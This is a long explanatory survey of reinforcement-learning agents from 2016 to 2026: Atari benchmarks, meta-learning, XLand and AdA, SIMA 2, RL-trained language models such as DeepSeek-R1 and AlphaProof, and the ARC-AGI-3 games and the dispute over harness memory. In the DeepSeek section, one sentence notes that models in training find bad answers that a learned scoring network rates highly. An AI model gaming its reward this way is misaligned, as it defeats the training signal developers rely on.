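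*Agent57* (2020) describes a DeepMind agent that doesn't use saved states. It receives a bonus for novelty, both within the current playthrough and over the whole of training. It also learns a range of policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and more often chooses the ones that do well in the game it is playing. It beat the human reference score in all 57 of the standard Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 9,352 points. This took 90 billion frames per game, about 47 years of play. Ecoffet and colleagues note that its tests were easier because they lacked sticky actions. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent, MEME, that passed the human score in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play.

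The human score in these comparisons comes from a player with two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average of the human world records at 123,000 per cent on the same scale, and the best agent it lists at 11,236 per cent.

Games that are hard to explore are still a problem when play is limited. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns longer skills, such as crossing a room, and can choose each as a single action. It finds these skills by working out which parts of a game are hard to reach from one another and learning to move between those parts. Skills it learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms it had not yet seen, a modest case of transfer within a game. In the ten hardest Atari games, with 200 million frames each, Wayfarer's median score was 69 per cent of the human level. In Pitfall!, neither Wayfarer nor any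 of the agents it was compared with scored above zero.

### Two hours of play

Other researchers gave agents as little practice as the human tester had. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions per game, or 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. It covers 26 games, chosen so that agents can make progress without advanced exploration. An early agent, SimPLe, averaged 33 per cent of the human level.

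EfficientZero (2021), the variant of MuZero that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about, averaged about 190 per cent of the human score, with a median above the human level. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and moves, and two hours of play provide few of these. EfficientZero also trains its predicted next hidden state to match the one computed from the real next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of when each reward arrives, because the exact timing is often hard to tell from the screen. Finally, it uses its current model to correct training targets that come from older, weaker play.

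BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) reached a similar level without search. It is a descendant of DQN with a much larger network, of about 39 million weights. To avoid overfitting to so little data, BBF resets parts of the network at intervals, penalises large weights, and learns to predict its own future internal states as an extra task (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). It also makes up to eight updates per action, while DQN made one every four actions. Its average score was about 225 per cent, but a few easy games such as Boxing and Breakout inflate that figure. The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, was about 105 per cent.

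Making the network larger did not by itself improve results in Feigenbaum and colleagues' tests. With two updates per action, BBF had an interquartile mean of 84 per cent. A version with about five times as many weights reached only 72 per cent, while five separate networks with pooled estimates reached 96 per cent, using eight times the computation.

### One set of settings for many tasks

DQN used the same settings for 49 games on one console. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, used one configuration for more than 150 tasks, including Atari, simulated robots and three-dimensional worlds. Like MuZero, it learns a model that predicts what its actions will lead to, but it uses the model for practice instead of search. Starting from situations in its memory, it simulates short sequences of actions and their rewards, and trains its policy and value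 function on them. To handle tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size, it compresses large numbers and rescales returns, whereas DQN clipped rewards to 1 or −1.

DreamerV3's best-known result came in Minecraft, where a player has to gather wood, make tools and smelt iron before mining a diamond. It was the first program to get diamonds from scratch, without human examples. It had some help, since it received a reward for each of 12 milestones along the way and the researchers made blocks break faster than usual. Training ran for 100 million steps, equal to nearly two months of play.

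*NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that DreamerV3 averages a human-normalised score of 125 per cent after two hours of play per Atari game. But DreamerV3 scored 0 in Freeway, where the player earns the first point only by getting the chicken across the whole road.

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) introduces EMERALD, an agent that also learns inside a model, and compares it with a similar agent, DIAMOND. The paper describes EfficientZero V2, which searches before every action, as the best on the benchmark. The table compares these results with those of the agents that had more practice.

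| System | Year | Play per game | Games | Result, relative to the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 38 days | 49 | Median 93.5% |
| MuZero | 2019 | Over 10 years | 57 | Median 2,041% |
| Go-Explore | 2020 | 6 years or more | 11 hard ones | Above it in all 11 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 47 years | 57 | Above it in all 57 |
| MEME | 2022 | 75 days | 57 | Above it in all 57 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 2 hours | 26 | Mean about 190% |
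| BBF | 2023 | 2 hours | 26 | Mean about 225% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2 hours | 26 | Mean about 243% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 2 hours | 26 | Mean 146% |
| DreamerV3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 26 | Mean 125% |
| EMERALD | 2025 | 2 hours | 26 | Mean 134% |
| Five pooled BBF networks | 2026 | 2 hours | 26 | Interquartile mean 96% |
| Wayfarer | 2026 | 38 days | 10 hard ones | Median 69% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because both the games and the human scores used as baselines differ. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a human score of 12.1 for Boxing. DQN's published result of 1,708 per cent in that game was based on a human score of 4.3, and would be about 600 per cent with the newer score.

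Even so, BBF came close to the tester's level with a 500th of DQN's play, about two hours per game instead of five weeks. Two hours of practice might be practical with a robot that wears out or an experiment that costs money, when five weeks would not be. Some of the gain comes from knowledge that people put into the algorithms, because researchers have compared and adjusted their methods on the same 26 games for years. But DreamerV3 works on a wide range of tasks, which suggests that much of the gain is not specific to those games.

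All of this progress reduced the experience an agent needs to retrain from scratch on each game. An agent that has mastered 25 of the games still begins the 26th with random weights, and has to learn again that objects persist, that some of them are dangerous and that it controls one of them.

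## Agents trained on many tasks so that they can learn new ones, 2016–2026

People learn an Atari game in minutes partly because they bring years of other experience to it. An agent might gain a similar advantage by training on many tasks instead of one. In 2016 two groups of researchers went further and trained networks to be good at learning. After training, these networks could work out an unfamiliar task within a few attempts, with no change to their weights.

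### Learning to play slot machines

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) began with two slot machines. Each pays 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying is a random number between 0 and 1. Over 100 pulls, a player choosing at random wins 50 times on average, and one who knew the odds would win about 67 times. A player who doesn't know the odds has to use some pulls to find out which machine is better.

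Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 such sessions, with new odds each time. The network was *recurrent*, which means that it carries an array of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next as a memory. After every pull it received its last choice and the reward that followed. Training adjusted the weights θ to raise the total reward of a whole session, averaged over the range *D* of possible machines:

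$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Here *m* is one pair of machines, and the policy π chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far in the session. Always pulling the same machine earns no more than choosing at random, because each machine is the better one half the time. The network can improve only by making its choices depend on earlier results.

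Suppose the left machine has paid on 6 of its first 10 pulls. The best estimate of its chance of paying is 7/12, or 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the untried right machine. A player who cared only about the next pull would stay on the left. But with 90 pulls to go, a few pulls on the right machine could reveal that it pays 80 per cent of the time. Over thousands of sessions, those that include such a test earn more on average, so training makes the agent more likely to test the untried machine.

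Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network new machines. It tried both and settled on the better one, losing less reward than two standard hand-designed methods. Only the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for this problem, did better. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance, so it was learning from its results and storing what it learned in the hidden state. Learning this way, without changing the weights, is called *in-context learning*. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a perfectly trained network would match the ideal strategy for someone who knows the range of possible machines but not the odds of the ones in front of them.

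Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, had the same idea and tested it with up to 50 slot machines. The title refers to a slow reinforcement learning algorithm that produces a fast one. The table gives average winnings. Thompson sampling, one of the hand-designed methods, guesses plausible odds for each machine from its record and pulls the one with the highest guess.

| Machines | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
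|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did at least as well as the hand-designed methods in short sessions but fell behind in the longest ones. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network was therefore large enough to represent the better strategy, but the slow reinforcement learning algorithm that trained it had failed to find that strategy.

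A trained network can also learn to give up immediate reward for information. In another of Wang and colleagues' games, there are 11 machines and only five pulls. One machine pays 5, nine pay 1, and the last pays at most 1, but the amount it pays reveals which machine pays 5. A player who starts with this last machine earns an average of 0.55 on the first pull and 5 on each of the other four, for a total of 20.55. Searching for the 5 by trial and error would earn about 11. The network learned to start with the informative machine.

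It could do something similar with pictures. In a task that psychologists had used with monkeys, one of two unfamiliar images always brings a reward and the other a penalty. After a single choice, the best networks picked the rewarded image every time, even with images they had never seen in training. The method was unreliable, though. With the best design and settings, only 43 per cent of training runs reached this level.

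### XLand: a generator of games

DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), generates three-dimensional worlds with different landscapes, objects and other players, and sets a goal for each player. The goals are built from simple relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by keeping an opponent in view. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute game.

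Most tasks picked at random are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from. Before training on a task, the program therefore tries it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that moves at random. It keeps the task if the agent rarely scores highly but usually beats the random player, and if the random player does badly. As the agent improves, harder tasks meet these conditions. Removing this selection from a simplified version of the system cut the score by about 65 per cent.

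The final agent came from five generations of training, each of which began by imitating the best agent of the one before. It earned reward on at least one step in 95 per cent of the test tasks, and the rest turned out to be impossible for people too. A more demanding measure is its average score on 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, none of which it had played before. It averaged 585 points, at least 65 per cent of the possible score.

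In one of these tasks, the agent had to reach an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not arise in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have had a habit of moving things around when stuck. The second explanation seems more likely, and such a habit is useful for an agent.

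XLand tested transfer without further learning. The agent had one game in which to meet the goal. It did not receive the reward as an input, so it had to judge from what it saw whether it had succeeded.

### Adaptive Agent: several attempts at the same task

DeepMind designed its next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), to learn quickly. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that change what objects do. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see the rules, so it has to find them by experiment. Some rules destroy the objects it needs.

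Each task allows one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every attempt, but the agent's memory lasts until the task changes. The setup is the same as with the slot machines, with attempts in place of pulls, and it rewards an agent for using early attempts to find out how things work.

Bauer and colleagues combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. The program kept an archive of the 1,000 most useful tasks, replacing them as the agent improved. It measured a task's usefulness by how far the agent's value estimates were from what happened on its last attempt at that task. Large errors are normal on a first attempt, but if they persist to the last, the agent probably still has something to learn.

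A plain recurrent network could not adapt in these tasks. AdA used a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models. It can directly access any moment in its stored history, which covered 1,800 steps, or four minutes, just enough for six attempts of the maximum length. Training ran for five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips and covered 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play.

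In one test task, AdA had to hold a black cube, but there was none at the start. One pair of objects turned into the cube when brought together, and another pair disappeared. When given only one or two attempts, AdA tried different pairs and sometimes reached a dead end. When given more, it found the right pair and then fetched it by a shorter route each time. After eight attempts, it did almost as well as a version that had trained on the test tasks.

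On 1,000 new tasks from the generator, extra attempts raised AdA's final score in more than 80 per cent of cases. The biggest gain came from adding a second attempt. AdA kept improving up to 13 attempts, although it had trained with at most six. It stopped improving after that, but a version trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept adapting for more than half an hour.

To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Players would remember a task they had already seen, so each player was given each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts. The median score rose about as steeply for AdA as for the players, particularly over the first few attempts. Players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a safer comparison than the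 scores themselves.

Larger AdA networks did better on first attempts, and their advantage grew as they adapted over further attempts. However, a large network trained from scratch did worse than a much smaller one, and overtook it only when it began by imitating a trained small network. Variety also helped. Networks trained on the full pool of tasks beat networks of the same size trained on 200 million tasks, and the gap was wider for the larger network. CoinRun had shown the same pattern with thousands of levels.

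AdA is much better evidence of fast learning than anything in the Atari results. It learned new tasks in minutes without any change to its weights, while DQN needed weeks of play to learn a game. But AdA had already had a century of simulated practice, all of it in XLand.

### One network for many games

Other researchers wanted a single network that could act in very different environments. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one set of weights to play Atari games, control robots and handle language. Unlike AdA, it learned from recorded data instead of its own trial and error. Gato avoided DQN's need for a separate network for every game, but as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, playing many familiar games is a different achievement from playing an unfamiliar one. A related system, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, trained on 41 Atari games, and its developers tested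 it on five others only after training it further on them.

SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a version of Google's language model Gemini that plays three-dimensional video games. It sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "gather wood". The SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) first trained it to imitate recorded human play, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check for success. In the games it was trained on, its success rate was roughly double its predecessor's and close to that of experienced players. The agent and the players had the same time limits, sometimes as short as three seconds, which held the players back.

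The SIMA Team tried it in four kinds of environment that were absent from this training:

| Unseen environment | Type of test | What may have been familiar |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024 | Scored tasks | Gathering, crafting and building, as in several training games |
| Minecraft | 50 scored tasks, each from 15 starting points | Gemini had read a great deal about the game |
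| The Gunk, a story-driven adventure | Demonstrations | Finding the way and using tools |
| Photorealistic worlds from Genie 3 | Demonstrations | Everyday scenes |

SIMA 2 completed non-trivial tasks in The Gunk and the Genie worlds, which it was not trained on. The SIMA Team calls this "robust generalization". These demonstrations show that the agent can succeed in new environments, but not how often it does. Its near-human results come from the games used in training.

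Genie 3 is a network that generates a world from a description and updates the picture as someone moves through it. The worlds used to test SIMA 2 did not exist when it was trained, so it could not have memorised them. Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, adds sound and more advanced physics, according to Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) in *Genie 4*. Google opened it to some paying subscribers in November 2026, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*. Generators like these could supply far more varied practice than XLand, whose objects came in three colours and four shapes.

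New environments usually have no reward signal, so the SIMA Team had one Gemini model propose tasks and another judge the attempts, then trained SIMA 2 on its own experience. SIMA 2 learned new skills in unfamiliar environments without human examples from them. Because this method changes the agent's weights, it is further training rather than the quick adaptation that AdA showed.

Results from 2026 suggest that experience of other games helps agents in new ones, within limits. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a network that learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. In unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher in relative terms than that of networks trained from scratch; a gain of that size would raise a success rate of 40 per cent to about 61 per cent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* cites a narrower test, in which another agent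 attempted two side quests that had been left out of its training on a game. Reinforcement learning on the rest of that game raised its success at the milestones in those quests from 34 and 48 per cent to 80 and 84 per cent.

### A learning rule that no one designed

People wrote the learning rules for all these systems. DQN's designers, for instance, had it predict Q-values and specified how it should correct them. An earlier DeepMind project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, investigated whether a program could discover both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions.

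In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a program had discovered a learning rule better than those designed by hand. Many agents learned in many environments using a trial version of the rule, and the program adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward. The agents' predictions had no meaning fixed in advance. According to *disco rl*, Google DeepMind's web page for the project, these predictions came to anticipate such things as large rewards and how uncertain the policy's choice of action would soon be.

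The first version, Disco57, scored an interquartile mean of 13.86 times the human level on Atari, ahead of earlier rules. Because the Atari games were used to develop the rule, other benchmarks are a better test. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, the rule also worked on Procgen, the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack, none of which the program had used. A second version, Disco103, was developed on a wider range of environments and performed better.

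According to the same notes, this is not fast adaptation, because an agent that uses the rule still starts each game with random weights and needs long practice. The rule improves retraining from scratch, and its results on unseen benchmarks show that a learning rule can generalise even when the agents that use it do not.

### How new is a held-out task?

Critics can object that AdA's test tasks were not truly new. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and even the handwritten ones used the same objects, relations and controls. On this view, AdA only worked out which of many familiar possibilities it was facing, as the agent in the hundreds of corridors did.

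In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments with pairs of slot machines, the two machines' chances of paying out always added up to 1, so a loss on one was as informative as a win on the other. Networks trained on such pairs learned them faster than networks trained on unrelated machines. They did worse on unrelated machines, because they had learned to rely on a connection that those machines lacked.

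A defender can reply that this limit applies to every learner. Wang and colleagues point out that learning from little data always requires some prior bias, which has to come from either a designer or earlier experience. If the future had nothing in common with the past, experience would be useless to anyone. People also rely on earlier experience, and they did far worse at Dubey and colleagues' climbing game without its familiar visual clues.

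The reply is correct, but it makes the question one of degree rather than yes or no. AdA's 25 billion training tasks combine a few elements, and AdA failed where the combination was rare. For example, it did not solve a handwritten task, which people solved, where the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. This almost never happens in XLand. Showing AdA what to do sometimes helped a great deal in other tasks, but Bauer and colleagues found that human demonstrations could not make up for what its training tasks lacked.

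*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a real test of transfer needs rules that were absent while the system was being developed, because designers may unintentionally tune a method to well-known benchmarks. The paper therefore tested its game-playing program on 19 held-out games and on new games built from written rules. The program could still query the software for the result of each move, so it had to plan in unfamiliar games but did not have to discover how they worked.

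## Language models trained by reinforcement, and the ARC-AGI-3 games, 2024–2026

Language models learn mostly from human writing, whereas AdA learned from 25 billion generated tasks. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict each next *token*, which is a word or part of one, in an enormous amount of text. From 2024, companies added a long stage of reinforcement learning, with the pretrained model as the starting policy. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. Two years later, models of this kind mastered a set of unfamiliar games on which the best of them had scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026.

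### Rewarding answers that turn out to be correct

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first experiment, R1-Zero, treats writing as a game. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token, and the reward comes at the end. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score the answers, because a model in training tends to find bad answers that such a network scores highly.

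The model writes 16 answers to each question. If answer *i* earns the reward *rᵢ*, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm, called GRPO, then adjusts the weights θ to maximise

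$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here ρ is the probability of an answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Raising ρ for a correct answer increases the sum only until ρ reaches 1 + ε, and this limit keeps each update small. The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

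This is close to the REINFORCE method that AlphaGo used in self-play, but it uses the group's average instead of a fixed standard. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. So the questions, like XLand's tasks, must be neither too easy nor too hard.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The total, about 5.3 million answers, is slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the model's success rate at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and start again when an approach failed. DeepSeek rewarded only format and result, so these habits spread because they led to correct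 answers more often.

The starting score of 15.6 per cent matters as much as the final 77.9. A network with random weights would write gibberish, never earn a reward and never improve, just as DQN never found the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining solves this exploration problem, because a model trained on a great deal of mathematics will sometimes answer correctly before reinforcement learning begins.

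DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's combination of tree search and a value network, but abandoned it. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and the researchers could not train a value network to judge unfinished reasoning well enough to guide the search.

### AlphaProof: AlphaZero with a proof checker

Search works better in mathematics if software can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The user states a theorem and applies one *tactic* at a time (such as "use induction on *n*"), and Lean either rejects the tactic or shows what remains to be proved. Lean therefore gives a program an exact simulator and a reliable way to judge the result, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, uses both.

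AlphaProof's network, which has about 3 billion weights, outputs likely tactics and an estimate of how much of the proof remains. A tree search tries the tactics. If a tactic splits the goal into several cases, the program has to prove all of them, so the search scores the split by its hardest case. The program receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

A prover needs many different theorems to train on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same position. DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on text and code, then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which produced about 80 million statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because each was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

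For very hard problems, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of about 600 contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. It took two to three days on some problems, while contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three. Retraining for each hard problem in this way is very different from learning within a few attempts.

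### New abilities or old ones?

Reinforcement learning makes language models more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything they had not learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

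For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it has lost a solution and gained none. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model already gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes the model favor reasoning it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new solutions.

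Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and often does when it makes hundreds of attempts at problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on recent AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. In another reply, *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer, more than 2,000 steps, and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the original model failed on every attempt and the trained one nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest.

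Whether a solution was "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows, and critics of the test by Yue and colleagues could have pressed this limit harder too. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, and a random player will eventually produce a perfect game of Go, but nobody would say that the untrained network could already play. The dispute is therefore about how rare a success can be and still be within reach of training. "Bringing out what was there" is a fair description when the model starts at 15.6 per cent, as DeepSeek's did. It fits less well when a company trains for much longer and each round starts from the solutions that the last one made likely.

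### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, wanted to test what a system does without the clear question that comes with most problems in this kind of training. In his first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, the solver must find a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Among language models without reinforcement learning, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", but noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

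ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24 per cent in the 2025 public competition, at 20 cents per puzzle. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes how the games work.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The player is not told what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. A language model's prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

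The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues' experiments with disguised games had shown that such prior knowledge helps human players. The games draw only on simple geometry and the ideas that objects persist, move and collide, and that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were different, the designers compared programs that solved them. The games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

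The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The private games are harder, and many of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them, seeing it for the first time, finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

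### Scoring by actions

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people who had also never seen the game. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median among the testers who completed it, and *a* is the agent's count, the level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people needed 20 actions for a level and an agent needed 40, the agent's score is (20/40)² = 25 per cent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions, so an agent that tried everything in turn would score almost nothing even if it eventually won. Thinking, writing notes and running code between actions do not lower the score. Official runs stop once the agent has used five times the human number of actions, so the score for a completed level is at least 4 per cent.

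Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An agent that matches people on the first two levels, scores 25 per cent on the third and gets stuck on the fourth earns (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25 per cent for the game. With a perfect third level it would have earned 6/15, or 40 per cent, the most anyone can get for three levels. The cap of 1.15 lets an agent make up for a weak level by beating people on another. The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115 per cent, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132 per cent.

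A score of 100 per cent represents better play than the average person's, because each baseline comes only from people who completed the level, and many testers did not finish. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### From below 1 per cent to 100

StochasticGoose, a small reinforcement learner, achieved the first good result when it won a preview competition with three hidden games in summer 2025, scoring 12.58 per cent. It used a four-layer convolutional network, much like DQN's, to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it could avoid those that wouldn't. The runner-up, which scored 6.71 per cent, kept a map of all the screens it had seen. Both programs searched for a winning sequence of actions more efficiently than at random, without working out the rules.

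When the full set of ARC-AGI-3 games appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation then studied 160 runs by the next two leading models, which both still scored below 1 per cent, and found that they kept making the same kinds of mistake.

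By July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.16 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September. The table gives commercial models' scores on the private games. From September it gives two scores for each model, because the foundation began to use a second *harness*, the software that passes screens to the model and carries out its actions.

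| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Some smaller models that did well on the puzzles still did very badly in the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was only slightly better at the puzzles, with 83.9 per cent, but scored 72.44 per cent in the games. Being able to infer a rule from given examples evidently does not guarantee that a model can find examples for itself.

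### The dispute over memory

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. After each action, it keeps the model's visible reply but discards its private reasoning. It also deletes the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. One screen takes 4,096 characters, so the record has room for about 42 screens.

OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this handicap explained much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The model had to work out the game again before every move, without its earlier reasoning and, in a long game, without its earlier moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, replaces an overlong record with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a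 sixth as much.

The foundation had reason to distrust special harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. With one harness, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a version of one game but stayed at 0 in another. A harness can contain its designers' understanding of particular games, and the score then reflects that understanding as well as the model's ability.

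OpenAI's settings let the model retain its memory but contain nothing about the games, and human testers could also remember what they had been thinking. AdA, too, could adapt only because its memory lasted from one attempt to the next. The score with memory is therefore the better measure of how fast a system can learn a new game. The standard score also depends on whether the model can tell what is worth writing down, and it is better for comparing companies. The foundation now publishes both scores.

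Astra scored much higher with OpenAI's memory settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six levels of reasoning before the model acts. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the memory settings. Even with reasoning set to "none", keeping the record raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. The model should have little private reasoning to keep at that level, so most of this gain probably came from handling the long record better.

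But the models themselves have improved a great deal since March. The best score in the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent while the harness stayed the same, so memory does not explain the rise.

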